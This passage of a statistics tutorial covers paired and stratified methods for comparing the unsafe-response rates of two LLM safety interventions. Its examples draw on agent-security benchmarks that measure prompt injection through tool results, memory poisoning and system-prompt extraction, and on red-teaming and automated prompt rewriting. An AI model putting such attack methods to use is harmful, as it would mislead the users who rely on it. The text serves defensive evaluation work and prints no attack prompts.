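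The evidence looks stronger because prompts that are hard under one intervention tend to be hard under the other. Scores under A and B have a correlation of 0.52, so pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by about half.

The two unsafe rates don't show how many prompts were discordant, meaning unsafe under exactly one intervention. Rates of 25% and 36.7% are compatible with anything from 7 to 37 discordant prompts. If every prompt that failed under A had also failed under B, there would be seven discordant prompts, all unsafe only under B, and an exact test would give a p-value of 0.016. If no prompt had failed under both, the p-value would be about 0.32. A team that runs a paired comparison should therefore publish the results for each prompt, or at least the four counts. Miller also asks for the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

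### McNemar's test

The 12 prompts that failed under both interventions and the 35 that failed under neither provide no evidence about which intervention is safer. That evidence comes only from the 13 discordant prompts, of which 10 failed under B and 3 under A. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

If the true rates are equal, a discordant prompt is as likely to count against A as against B, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test therefore uses the binomial distribution for 13 coin tosses. The probability of three or fewer heads is

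[C(13, 0) + C(13, 1) + C(13, 2) + C(13, 3)] / 2^13 = (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 8,192 = 0.046.

Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.092.

The exact test is conservative because its p-value can take only a few values. With 13 discordant prompts, a 10–3 split gives 0.092 and an 11–2 split gives 0.022, with nothing in between. A team that rejects equality when the p-value is below 0.05 makes a false claim in only 2.2% of such experiments, but it misses more real differences than it would at a 5% error rate. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286/2)/8,192 = 0.057 for the 10–3 split. This version doesn't guarantee a false positive rate below 5%, but in practice it seldom exceeds that rate by much.

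| Test on the second data set | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.16 |
| Paired z-test | 0.047 |
| McNemar, normal approximation | 0.052 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.057 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.092 |

The paired z-test gives too small a p-value here, partly because it estimates the variance from the observed differences after subtracting their average, so a lopsided result shrinks its own standard error. McNemar's normal approximation instead uses the variance that would apply if the rates were equal, which puts the difference at 7/√13 = 1.94 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.052.

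The other reason is that both calculations use a smooth curve to approximate a count that moves in steps. With 13 discordant prompts, the margin between the two interventions must be an odd number, so the observed margin of 7 corresponds to the interval from 6 to 8 on the curve. The approximation starts the tail at 7, which leaves out the half of that interval between 6 and 7. Starting at 6 instead raises the p-value to 0.096, close to the exact 0.092.

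How much this matters depends on the number of discordant prompts. If the interventions are equal, the paired z-test on 60 prompts is significant at the 5% level in 3.9% of experiments with 12 discordant prompts, 9.2% of those with 13 and 5.7% of those with 14. The team in the example had 13, which has the highest false positive rate of the three. Still, a decision should not depend on whether a p-value is 0.047 or 0.057, and all the paired tests give moderate evidence against B.

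### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip permutation test gives the same answer and works for more kinds of data. If the labels A and B were interchangeable, each prompt's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

In the second data set, flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the signs of the 13 discordant prompts matter, and these have 2^13 = 8,192 combinations. The total is at least 7 or at most −7 in 756 of them, so the p-value is 756/8,192 = 0.092, the same as in the exact McNemar test.

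The sign-flip test has an advantage over McNemar's test when the team collects several responses per prompt. If a prompt gets 3 unsafe responses out of 10 under A and 5 out of 10 under B, the difference in rates is 0.2, which the sign-flip test can handle but McNemar's test cannot. With many such prompts, there are too many combinations of signs to list, so analysts draw several thousand at random. The test assumes that the prompts are independent, which is not true when a team writes many of them from common templates.

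### Intervals for small paired samples

The normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 23.2 percentage points for B's rate minus A's. The approximation fails when no prompt is discordant, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval has no width, even though 60 prompts can't prove the interventions identical.

The Bonett–Price interval repairs this by adding one imaginary prompt to each type of discordant result. The counts become 11 and 4 out of 62, and the interval is

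7/62 ± 1.96 × √([15/62 − (7/62)²] / 62),

or −0.6 to 23.2 points. With no discordant prompts at all, it would run from −4.5 to +4.5 points, a more believable statement of what 60 prompts can show.

Two other intervals avoid the same problem. Newcombe's method calculates an interval for each unsafe rate and combines them, allowing for the correlation between the arms. Tango's interval contains every difference that a score test would not reject. For a difference of zero, the score test is the normal approximation to McNemar's test, which has a p-value of 0.052, so Tango's interval just includes zero.

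A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value was before the test. For paired scores, Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for the two rates and a prior for their correlation that puts more weight on positive values. A computer draws 10,000 combinations of the two rates and the correlation from these priors and weights each by how well it predicts the four counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates.

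This approach also gives the probability that one intervention is less safe than the other. A simpler version uses only the discordant prompts and treats every possible split between A and B as equally plausible beforehand. With a 10–3 result, it gives a 97% probability that B is less safe. Readers may find this probability easier to use than a p-value, but it depends on the prior.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses large simulations with 15 to 100 test items to test which intervals work on small samples. The results determine the default methods in evalstats, the paper's free Python package. The table shows selected intervals for paired pass-or-fail scores on synthetic data. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true difference, which should be 95%, and the worst case is the lowest coverage in any simulated setting.

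| Interval | Average coverage | Worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26 points |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27 points |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28 points |
| Paired Bayesian | 97.4% | 89.0% | 27 points |
| May–Johnson, with a minimum width | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21 points |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 19 points |

Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price together with the mid-p test, and rejects the narrower May–Johnson interval because of its worst-case performance. The ranking doesn't clearly separate the top four methods, because each setting had only 300 repetitions. A coverage near 90% therefore has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the best and worst of the four differ by 2.7 points. Any of the four would suit a team with a few dozen prompts, but Arawjo finds that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items.

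The bootstrap, which many analysts use by default, performs far worse. It repeatedly resamples the observed prompts with replacement and measures how much the result varies. If the observed sample contains no prompt that fails only under A, none of the new samples can contain one either, and the interval is much too narrow. Several of the synthetic settings were deliberately lopsided to provoke such failures, so the 78% average coverage makes the bootstrap look worse than it is in ordinary use. On subsets of real benchmark results, the bootstrap covered the true difference 83% of the time with 15 items, 91% with 30 and 95.5% with 100.

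Arawjo also compared the exact McNemar test with its mid-p version. In synthetic experiments with no true difference, the exact test gave a false positive 1.0% of the time and the mid-p version 1.9%. When there was a true difference, the exact test detected it in 28.4% of experiments and the mid-p version in 33.2%. On real benchmark results, the mid-p version's false positive rate averaged 3.2% and reached 8.7% in the worst setting. The extra detections justify the higher false positive rate unless a team needs a strict guarantee on that rate.

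Ignoring the pairing reduces statistical power, even with a good interval. A Bayesian method that treated the two interventions' results as independent detected true differences in 14.6% of the synthetic experiments, compared with 24.4% for the paired version.

### The disagreement over normal approximations

Miller bases his intervals on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. He thinks it applies to any evaluation with finite variance and many questions. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

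The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions, and they deliberately give no exact threshold. They object that nobody can tell in advance whether a particular test set is large enough, while the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large sets. Miller does not claim that his intervals suit a few dozen prompts, but in a fictional example he applies them to a coding test with only 164 problems.

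Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with known success rates. They drew both rates uniformly between 0 and 1, drew a correlation that was usually positive, and generated 200 data sets for each of 100 combinations at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At the smaller sizes, intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap fell far short of their stated coverage, while the paired Bayesian intervals came close. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals for a single, unpaired model contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

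These simulations favour the Bayesian method because the data came from the same distributions that it assumes. In further runs with different distributions, its coverage still approached the target at least as quickly as the normal approximation's. More important for safety comparisons, the two methods performed very similarly when the true rates were equal, but the normal approximation did worse than the Bayesian method as the rates moved apart. The normal approximation is therefore more likely to misstate the size of a large difference than to show a difference where none exists.

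Arawjo's results do not settle the dispute, because their "Wald" interval treats paired arms as independent and is not the one Miller recommends. The dispute is only about how to turn a standard error into an interval or a p-value. The variance formula is exact at any sample size and explains why pairing helps. With a few dozen prompts, the methods based on counts are still fairly clearly the better choice, since they are safer and take no more work.

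### Matching more than the prompts

Two runs on identical prompts can still differ in details unrelated to either intervention. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied such details in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the tools they use. In one 400-case setting of the benchmark, a random seed in the programming language sets the order in which the agent sees its tools. Changing only that seed altered up to 17% of one agent's results.

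One defence, the "sandwich" defence, repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points with one seed and by 1.8 with another. Both comparisons used the same 400 cases with and without the defence, so pairing by prompt did not make the estimates stable.

Bounite and Iklassov replaced the seed with random keys, each shuffling the tools separately for every case, and compared two designs. In the disjoint design, the defended agent ran under six keys and the undefended agent under six others. In the matched design, both ran under the same eight keys, so every case had the same tool order in both arms. The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points. "Warning" is a defence that wraps a caution around the task.

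| Defence and agent | Disjoint keys | Matched keys |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 | −26.3 |
| Warning, Qwen3.5-9B | −9.1 | −9.7 |
| Warning, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −27.1 | −27.3 |
| Sandwich, Llama-3.1-8B | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| Sandwich, Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Sandwich, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The design matters mainly when effects are small. In the disjoint design, the defended agents happened to receive keys that, even without any defence, produced a higher attack success rate than the other six, by 1.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting these differences from the disjoint estimates gives −4.8 and +0.4, almost exactly the matched results. Matching removed this chance imbalance, which was like an uneven split of prompts but in the tool order.

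On Qwen3.5-9B, the imbalance was large enough to be misleading. With the disjoint design, the sandwich defence appeared to make the agent less safe (adjusted p = 0.013), but with matched keys the p-value was 0.25.

The matched analysis used a sign-flip test on the eight differences, one per key. Eight differences have only 256 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.047 after adjustment for six comparisons. Lower p-values in the disjoint design therefore do not mean that it was more sensitive. These first comparisons were exploratory, since they extended earlier runs. Bounite and Iklassov then specified a test in advance, with eight new keys in both arms. The estimated effect of the sandwich defence was −4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B (adjusted p = 0.016), and there was no clear effect for Qwen3.5-9B (+0.3 points, p = 0.125).

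A team could also match the arms by using one fixed tool order, but the result might hold only for that order. Listing the tools alphabetically instead of in reverse raised the attack success rate of the undefended Llama-3.1-8B by 18.8 points, because the benchmark's naming style puts the malicious tools first alphabetically. Using several random orders, the same ones in each arm, avoids both problems. The same reasoning applies to anything else that could shift results between runs, including the judge, the sampling settings and the server.

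### What pairing leaves

The variance of a paired difference has two parts,

[Var(*b* − *a*) + *W*(A) + *W*(B)] / *n*,

where *W*(A) and *W*(B) are the average response noise under each intervention. Var(*b* − *a*) measures how much the effect of switching from A to B differs between prompts.

Response noise is usually the larger part of the variance when the team collects one response per prompt. In the earlier example, A had unsafe rates of 5% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, and B had 15% and 45%. Switching from A to B therefore raises the unsafe rate by 10 points on easy prompts and lowers it by 15 on hard ones. Even though the effects go in opposite directions, the difference between them contributes only 0.016 to a total variance of 0.347. The other 95% is response noise, which the team can reduce by collecting more responses per prompt.

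Variation in the effect across prompts matters more for interpretation than for precision. Like variation in difficulty, it adds uncertainty only to claims about a wider population of prompts. But it can also cause a paired average to hide a trade-off. If B fixes ten prompts and breaks ten others, the risk difference is zero even though the interventions are not interchangeable. The analyst should read the discordant prompts, which takes a few minutes on a small set, to see whether they have something in common.

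Pairing can fail when some prompts have no result under one of the interventions. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's comparisons, a defence that puts markers around the user's task caused the software serving Mistral-Nemo-12B to reject between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests. The benchmark counted the rejected requests as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, about the same as without the defence. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all the runs, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

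The team should therefore drop a prompt from both arms if it has no valid result in one of them, and report how many prompts it dropped. Otherwise, if the missing prompts are mostly hard ones, the arm missing them will again have easier prompts than the other. Even after dropping these prompts, the comparison covers only prompts that gave valid results under both interventions.

### When the same prompt is not the same test

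Pairing assumes that a prompt poses the same challenge to both interventions and that running it under one does not affect the result under the other. These assumptions are safe for fixed text sent to two systems in fresh conversations, but less safe when a person or program changes the prompts, or the conversation itself changes, depending on the system's replies.

Human red-teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe responses, learn as they work. Suppose each tester succeeds on 30% of tasks with the first system they attack and 40% with the second, whichever system that is. If everyone attacks system A first, system B looks less safe by ten percentage points, even though the two are equally safe. Randomly choosing which system each tester attacks first gives both an expected attack success rate of 35%.

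Randomizing the order cancels the effect of learning only if the learning is symmetric. It isn't symmetric if, for example, tricks discovered against A transfer well to B but tricks discovered against B are useless against A. The safest data then come from the first system each tester attacked. Using only those data creates a split design, in which tester skill as well as task difficulty can be unbalanced between the systems.

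A paired comparison that uses attacks built for one system is biased, even though it looks fair. Suppose a team screens the 60 prompts of the first example on A and keeps those that drew an unsafe response. On average it keeps 21, of which 3 are easy and 18 hard. If the team counts the screening responses as A's results, A's unsafe rate is 100%, while B's expected rate is 53%. The interventions are equally effective, and if the team collects fresh responses from A, A's expected rate is also 53%.

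Sampling fresh responses does not make the comparison fair if the prompts were screened on A and the interventions have different weaknesses. Suppose A fails on 60% of role-play prompts and 10% of coded ones, and B does the reverse. Over the original 60 prompts, both have an expected unsafe rate of 35%. Keeping only the prompts on which A failed leaves mostly role-play prompts, so on fresh responses A's expected unsafe rate is 53% and B's is 17%.

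The same problem is worse when software rewrites a prompt until A fails and the team then tests B on the final text. It is fairer to pair the harmful goals than the finished prompts. The team gives the attack software the same goal and the same number of attempts against each intervention, lets it adapt to each one separately, and records whether it succeeds. Differences in goal difficulty still cancel, though the attack's randomness adds noise.

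Conversations diverge for a similar reason. If A refuses the opening message and B responds with a question, a user would naturally reply differently to each. Replaying a transcript recorded with A keeps the user's messages identical, but it is less realistic because B has to continue from replies it would not have given. Evaluators can instead pair scenarios, using the same opening message and the same instructions for a real or simulated user, and judge each conversation as a whole. The result then includes how each intervention changes the user's behaviour, which is usually part of what a team wants to know. But as conversations get longer, their outcomes are likely to have less in common, so pairing adds less precision.

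With live traffic, a team can sometimes run a copy of each request through the other intervention in the background. But privacy rules may forbid this, and an agent that sends emails or makes purchases should not act twice. When the team can't copy requests, it has to split them between the interventions and account for unequal difficulty in some other way.

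## Balancing difficulty by stratification when prompts are split

Stratification accounts for unequal difficulty by comparing the interventions only within strata, which are groups of prompts of similar difficulty. With two strata, easy and hard, the analyst compares the easy prompts under A with the easy prompts under B, does the same for the hard prompts, and averages the two differences. A team can form the strata before it assigns prompts to the interventions or after it has collected the responses. Either way, it needs a difficulty label for every prompt.

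### Labelling difficulty before the run

The most direct label for a prompt's difficulty is its unsafe rate on a reference model. If both interventions modify the same model, the unmodified model is the natural reference. Labels based on only a few responses are noisy. The table shows the effect of this noise in the first example, where easy prompts draw unsafe responses 10% of the time and hard ones 60%, assuming the reference model has the same rates. The last column gives the share of the variance in the estimated difference that stratifying by the label removes.

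| Reference responses per prompt | Unsafe responses needed for the label "hard" | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2 or more | 19% |
| 10 | 4 or more | 24% |
| Difficulty known exactly | – | 27% |

Ten responses per prompt come close to the limit. For 60 prompts that means 600 reference responses, ten times as many as the comparison itself needs, but the team can reuse the labels in later comparisons.

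The type of harm or attack is an easier label to obtain. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 tasks designed to make tool-using agents cause harm, with 100 tasks for each of six types of attack. Without any added defence, the average failure rate ranged from 9.0% for dangerously ambiguous requests to 54.4% for each of two types of attack on the agent's memory. Based on the published rates, stratifying by attack type would remove 15% to 26% of the variance, depending on the model.

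That is a useful gain from a label that takes no extra work, but it may not carry over from one model to another. Instructions planted in tool results succeeded in 35% of tasks on Kimi K2.5 and in none on Claude Opus 4.7. A category can also mix very different prompts. Of the 100 tasks on extracting protected information, 30 were attempts to get an exact secret or the system prompt, while 49 were only questions about the agent's policies or architecture.

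Human judgement can be a poor substitute for either label. The SafeClawBench tasks come with difficulty tags from their construction, and 477 of the 600 are tagged "hard". Stratifying by these tags would do little to balance difficulty, because about four-fifths of the prompts would fall in one stratum.

A language model can rate the prompts instead. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that asking a model to predict each outcome directly gave answers that were too similar. For example, it predicted that none of about 1,000 defendants would reoffend. It did better when it compared two cases at a time and chose the one more likely to have the outcome. They asked about each pair in both orders, because the model slightly favoured whichever case came first, and scored each case by its number of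 wins. In one setting, which involved citations of scientific papers, the scores improved precision about as much as a sample nearly 50% larger would have.

Sixty prompts make only 3,540 ordered pairs, so the method takes little compute for a small safety comparison. But Lowe and colleagues did not test it on harmful prompts, which a model may refuse to compare or rank by how shocking they sound. A team could check the ranking against reference responses on a few prompts before relying on it.

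### Labels from undefended runs in SafeClawBench

Tian and colleagues also built difficulty labels from responses, in a separate, larger run of 2,125 tasks. They gave each task to up to eight undefended models and counted the models on which the attack succeeded. Their labels describe how easy a task is to attack, so their "easy" tasks are the hardest to respond to safely.

| Models on which the attack succeeded | Name in SafeClawBench | Tasks | Share |
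|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Easy | 150 | 7.1% |
| 2 to 4 | Medium | 668 | 31.4% |
| 1 | Hard | 528 | 24.8% |
| 0 | Unsolved | 779 | 36.7% |

One response from each of eight models gives only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. A task with a 10% chance of success on every model would land in the "unsolved" group 43% of the time, in "hard" 38% and in "medium" 19%. The top group also consists mostly of one type of attack, since 123 of its 150 tasks are attempts to plant false or malicious content in the agent's memory.

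Tian and colleagues used these labels only to interpret their results. They compared defences by matching, so each model attempted the same tasks under both defences in a comparison. They applied a sign-flip test with 100,000 random permutations to each of 16 comparisons, and then the Holm correction, which raises the p-values to allow for the number of tests.

The defences were all instructions in the prompt. A very long set of safety instructions had a lower failure rate than a shorter, layered set on two of the eight models, by 2.1 points on Kimi K2.5 and 4.8 points on Qwen3-235B. There was no clear difference on the other six. On the same two models, the long set also had a lower failure rate than a brief reminder placed before and after the user's message, but on GPT-5.4 its failure rate was 3.3 points higher than the reminder's.

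These comparisons had between 414 and 2,125 tasks each. A team that sampled 60 tasks at random from the same pool would expect about 22 from the "unsolved" group, where there is little room to lower the failure rate, and only about four from the group most likely to produce unsafe responses. In a split design, how those four were divided between the arms could noticeably affect the result.

### Keeping the compared responses out of the labels

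A difficulty label must not depend on the responses the team is comparing. In the extreme case, the team labels a prompt hard if its response in the comparison is unsafe and easy if the response is safe. Every response in the hard stratum is then unsafe and every response in the easy stratum is safe, whichever intervention produced it, so the stratified difference is always zero, however much the interventions differ.

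If even some of the responses used to label difficulty are also used in the comparison, stratification can remove part of the real difference between interventions. Suppose all prompts are equally difficult, with an unsafe rate of 20% under A, 40% under B and 50% on the reference model. The team labels each prompt from three responses, two from the reference model and one from the comparison, and calls the prompt hard if at least two are unsafe. The expected stratified difference is then about 16 points instead of 20. A's safe responses make its prompts more likely to be labeled easy, so A appears to have received easier prompts, and the analysis corrects for this apparent difference even though A's own responses created it.

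The SafeClawBench labels come from runs without any defence, so they are suitable for comparing two defences with each other. They would be unsuitable for comparing a defence with those same undefended runs, and the team would need fresh undefended responses for that comparison.

### Stratified random assignment

If the labels exist before the run, the team can prevent an uneven split altogether:

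1. Sort the prompts into strata, in the example 30 easy and 30 hard.
2. Shuffle each stratum with a random number generator, then give the first half to A and the second half to B. If a stratum has an odd number of prompts, toss a coin to decide which arm gets the extra one.
3. Collect and judge the responses, calculate the difference in unsafe rates within each stratum, and average these differences.

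With strata numbered *k*, the estimated risk difference and its standard error are

- difference = Σ *w*ₖ (*p*_Bk − *p*_Ak)
- standard error = √( Σ *w*ₖ² [ *p*_Ak(1 − *p*_Ak)/*n*_Ak + *p*_Bk(1 − *p*_Bk)/*n*_Bk ] )

where *p*_Ak is the unsafe rate under A in stratum *k*, *n*_Ak is the number of prompts behind it, and *w*ₖ is the stratum's weight in the chosen mix of prompts.

In the example, splitting each stratum 15–15 lowers the standard error from 12.3 to 10.5 points. An ordinary random split would need 83 prompts instead of 60 to match that. Morgan and Rubin (2012) show in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* that no balancing or linear adjustment can remove more than *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the labels predict. With one response per prompt, *R*² can't exceed the share that comes from difficulty, which is 27% in the example.

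In live traffic, requests arrive one at a time, so the team can't sort the whole set first. It can still assign requests in small blocks within each category, for instance by sending two of every four to each intervention in random order.

### Matched pairs and rerandomisation

Two strata are too coarse if difficulty varies continuously. The team can instead rank the prompts by difficulty, pair neighbours, and toss a coin to decide which prompt in each pair goes to A. This is still a split design. Matching removes the effect of differences in difficulty between pairs but not within them. In the example it would do no better than two strata, since the easy prompts are all equally easy and the hard ones equally hard.

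Matching and stratification become awkward when the team wants to balance many properties at once, such as difficulty, length, language and type of harm. Sixty prompts soon run out if every combination needs its own stratum. The team can use rerandomisation instead. It writes down a rule for acceptable balance, then splits the prompts at random repeatedly until a split meets the rule. It collects responses only after that.

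Morgan and Rubin measure imbalance with the Mahalanobis distance,

*M* = **d**′ **S**⁻¹ **d**,

where **d** lists the differences between the arms' averages on each property and **S** is the covariance matrix of those differences over random splits. This puts all the properties on a common scale and avoids counting correlated ones twice. The team accepts a split if *M* is at most some threshold *a*. With *k* properties, arms of equal size and approximately normal averages, rerandomisation multiplies the variance of each difference in **d** by

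*v* = P(χ²ₖ₊₂ ≤ *a*) / P(χ²ₖ ≤ *a*),

where χ²ₖ follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. If the interventions also differ by the same amount on every prompt, the variance of the estimated effect falls by (1 − *v*)*R*². For example, with five properties and a threshold that only 1% of random splits would pass, *v* is 0.08. If the properties together have an *R*² of 27%, the variance of the effect falls by 25%, nearly the maximum.

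The rule for accepting a split has to be fixed in advance, and swapping the labels A and B must never change whether a split passes. If the arms are also equal in size, the estimate is unbiased. Redrawing until the split "looks fair" does not guarantee this. A very strict rule leaves too few acceptable splits for a permutation test, and Morgan and Rubin advise caution when fewer than about 1,000 remain. This is rarely a problem, since even 30 prompts can be split equally in more than 100 million ways.

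Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025), in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*, examine whether splitting again is worthwhile when the analyst will adjust for the same properties afterwards. In very large samples, it adds no precision. In their simulations, it improved precision in smaller samples and made different adjustment methods agree more closely, leaving the analyst less room to pick the most flattering one. Splitting a few dozen prompts again takes a computer only a moment, so there is little reason not to do it.

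### Repeating the assignment in the permutation test

A permutation test for a split design estimates how large a difference the assignment of prompts alone could produce if the interventions were identical. The computer keeps each response as it is, reassigns the prompts many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. It has to reassign them by the same procedure the team used. Senn (2004), in *Added values*, sums up this principle as "As ye randomise so shall ye analyse". The principle goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

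Suppose a team splits 30 easy and 30 hard prompts evenly between interventions A and B. Unsafe responses occur on 1 easy and 6 hard prompts under A (23%), and on 2 easy and 12 hard prompts under B (47%). A test that shuffles all 60 prompts freely gives a p-value of 0.10. Shuffling the easy and hard prompts separately, so that each arm keeps 15 of each, gives 0.056. The free shuffle gives a larger p-value because about 80% of its splits put unequal numbers of hard prompts in the two arms, which the team's procedure rules out. Those splits produce larger differences by chance, so the observed difference looks less unusual.

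The same logic applies to the other designs. For matched pairs, the computer swaps A and B within each pair, which is the sign-flip test. For rerandomisation, it discards every simulated split that fails the balance rule.

Ordinary standard errors have the same fault as the free shuffle. Morgan and Rubin point out that better balance lowers the true standard error but slightly raises the ordinary formula's estimate of it, because the variation removed from between the arms remains within them. A team that stratifies assignment but ignores the strata in the analysis will therefore report an interval that is too wide and miss real differences that its design could have detected.

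### Stratifying after the run

In the first example, the team split all 60 prompts at random without using strata, and arm B received 18 of the 30 hard prompts. The team can still analyse the results by stratum, which statisticians call post-stratification, using the same formulas as before. *Stratified Permutational Berry--Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) explains that this works because, given the number of prompts each arm received in each stratum, the estimate behaves exactly as if the team had planned those numbers.

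B's unsafe rate minus A's is 1/12 − 2/18 = −2.8 points for easy prompts and 11/18 − 7/12 = +2.8 points for hard ones. Each stratum holds half the prompts, so the stratified risk difference is

0.5 × (−2.8) + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.

For the odds ratio, the usual method is the one that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959. If *u* is the number of unsafe responses, *s* the number of safe ones and *N*ₖ the number of prompts in stratum *k*, the combined odds ratio is

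Σ (*u*_Bk × *s*_Ak / *N*ₖ) / Σ (*u*_Ak × *s*_Bk / *N*ₖ).

In the example, this is (1 × 16/30 + 11 × 5/30) / (2 × 11/30 + 7 × 7/30) = 71/71 = 1. The table shows both results beside the unadjusted ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Unadjusted | Stratified |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, B minus A | 10 points (−14 to +34) | 0 points (−21 to +21) |
| Odds ratio, B against A | 1.56 (0.53 to 4.5) | 1.00 (0.28 to 3.6) |

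Stratifying moves the estimated risk difference by ten points but narrows its interval only from ±24 to ±21. The team now has no evidence that A is safer, but it has not shown that the two are equally safe. The intervals are approximate because the easy prompts drew only three unsafe responses in total.

The interval for the odds ratio gets wider in relative terms despite the gain in precision, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. With these unsafe rates, a small real effect has a log odds ratio about 38% larger within strata than overall, but the standard error is only about 17% larger, so a real difference is easier to detect after stratifying.

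Post-stratification recovers nearly everything that a stratified assignment would have achieved. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, treats each stratum as a small trial of its own. An uneven split makes such a trial less efficient but not invalid. If a fraction *f* of a stratum's prompts is in one arm, the variance is larger than with an even split by a factor of

1 / (1 − 4(*f* − ½)²).

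In the example, *f* is 0.4 for one stratum and 0.6 for the other, so the factor is 1/0.96 and the true standard error is 10.7 points instead of 10.5. Averaged over all random splits of the 60 prompts, the variance is only about 2% higher with post-stratification than with stratified assignment.

### The dispute over observed imbalance

The two analyses of the example give estimates of ten points and zero, and both are defensible. The unadjusted estimate is right on average over all random splits, but biased by ten points for the split the team got. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) calls bias given the actual assignment ex-post bias, and bias over all possible assignments ex-ante bias.

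Statisticians have argued for decades about which of these matters. Defenders of randomisation emphasise its long-run guarantees, while critics reply that a long-run average is irrelevant to the experiment in hand. Senn illustrates the issue with a game in which someone rolls a red die and then a black one, and a statistician must give the probability that they total 10. The probability is 1/12 before either roll, and it stays 1/12 if the red die lands hidden under a cup. If the statistician sees the red die, the probability becomes 0 after a 1, 2 or 3 and 1/6 after a 4, 5 or 6. The original 1/12 is still correct on average, but the statistician should no longer use it.

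The red die corresponds to the mix of prompts in each arm. A team that has difficulty labels can see the die and should use that information. For properties nobody has measured, such as an unnoticed feature of the wording, the die is still under the cup and the ordinary interval makes the correct allowance. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, a paper for a Royal Statistical Society meeting, includes the principle that "Conditional inference trumps marginal inference". He presents this approach as a compromise between the two camps, in which randomisation protects against unknown factors but doesn't excuse the analyst from using known ones.

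This argument is convincing for a small safety comparison. The strongest reason to leave an estimate unadjusted is that adjustment lets analysts choose the result they like. A team can prevent this by specifying its labels and strata before it collects any responses.

The team should not use a significance test to decide whether to adjust, since such a test failed to detect the imbalance in the example's 18–12 split. Such tests also produce false alarms. Morgan and Rubin calculate that with ten independent properties, at least one will differ significantly between the arms in 40% of properly randomised experiments.

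The mistake has a long history in medicine. *Randomisation and baseline comparisons in clinical trials* (1990) reviewed 80 trial reports in four leading journals and found that 41% handled comparisons of patients' initial characteristics inadequately. *Testing for baseline balance in clinical trials* (1994) recommended choosing the important characteristics in the trial plan and adjusting for them whether or not they turn out to be balanced.

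Adding prompts does not solve this problem. Senn (1989), in *Covariate imbalance and random allocation in clinical trials*, concludes that imbalance distorts significance tests as much in large trials as in small ones. More prompts shrink the false gap caused by imbalance, but they shrink the standard error at the same rate. A split 1.5 standard deviations from even therefore shifts the test statistic by the same amount however many prompts there are.

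### How stratification fails

Post-stratification needs at least one prompt from each arm in every stratum. If a stratum has only four of the 60 prompts, as the most difficult group does in a typical sample from SafeClawBench's pool, an ordinary random split puts all four in the same arm 11% of the time. The stratified risk difference is then undefined. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate can still be computed, because such a stratum adds zero to both sums, but it no longer covers the most difficult prompts. A stratified assignment would guarantee two prompts per arm, but two responses are too few to estimate a variance. If both are safe, the stratum's estimated unsafe rate in that arm is zero, and so is its estimated variance. It is better to merge small strata with their neighbours before the run.

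A few strata are usually enough. If the prompts' unsafe probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *K* strata of equal size account for 1 − 1/*K*² of the variance in difficulty, which is 75% for two strata, 89% for three and 96% for five. Prompts within a stratum still differ in difficulty, so one arm can get the harder half of the "hard" prompts.

Wrong labels waste effort but do not bias the comparison, provided that the team fixed them beforehand and assigned the prompts at random. If the labels are unrelated to difficulty, stratifying 60 prompts after the run increases the variance by about 2% with two equal strata and about 12% with six, because the arms get uneven numbers of prompts in each stratum. Stratified assignment makes those numbers even, so useless labels leave the true variance unchanged. A team that doubts its labels therefore has more reason to stratify before the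 run than after it.

Choosing the strata after seeing the results is the most damaging mistake, because it can bias the comparison towards whichever result the analyst prefers. In the first example, a team could report the unadjusted difference of ten points if it favours A, or the stratified difference of zero if it favours B. Several possible labels and cut-offs may produce dozens of estimates to choose from. The plan should therefore state the label, the cut-offs, the weights and the rule for merging small strata, and the team should publish both the unadjusted and stratified estimates.

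## Adjusting for difficulty with regression and baseline scores

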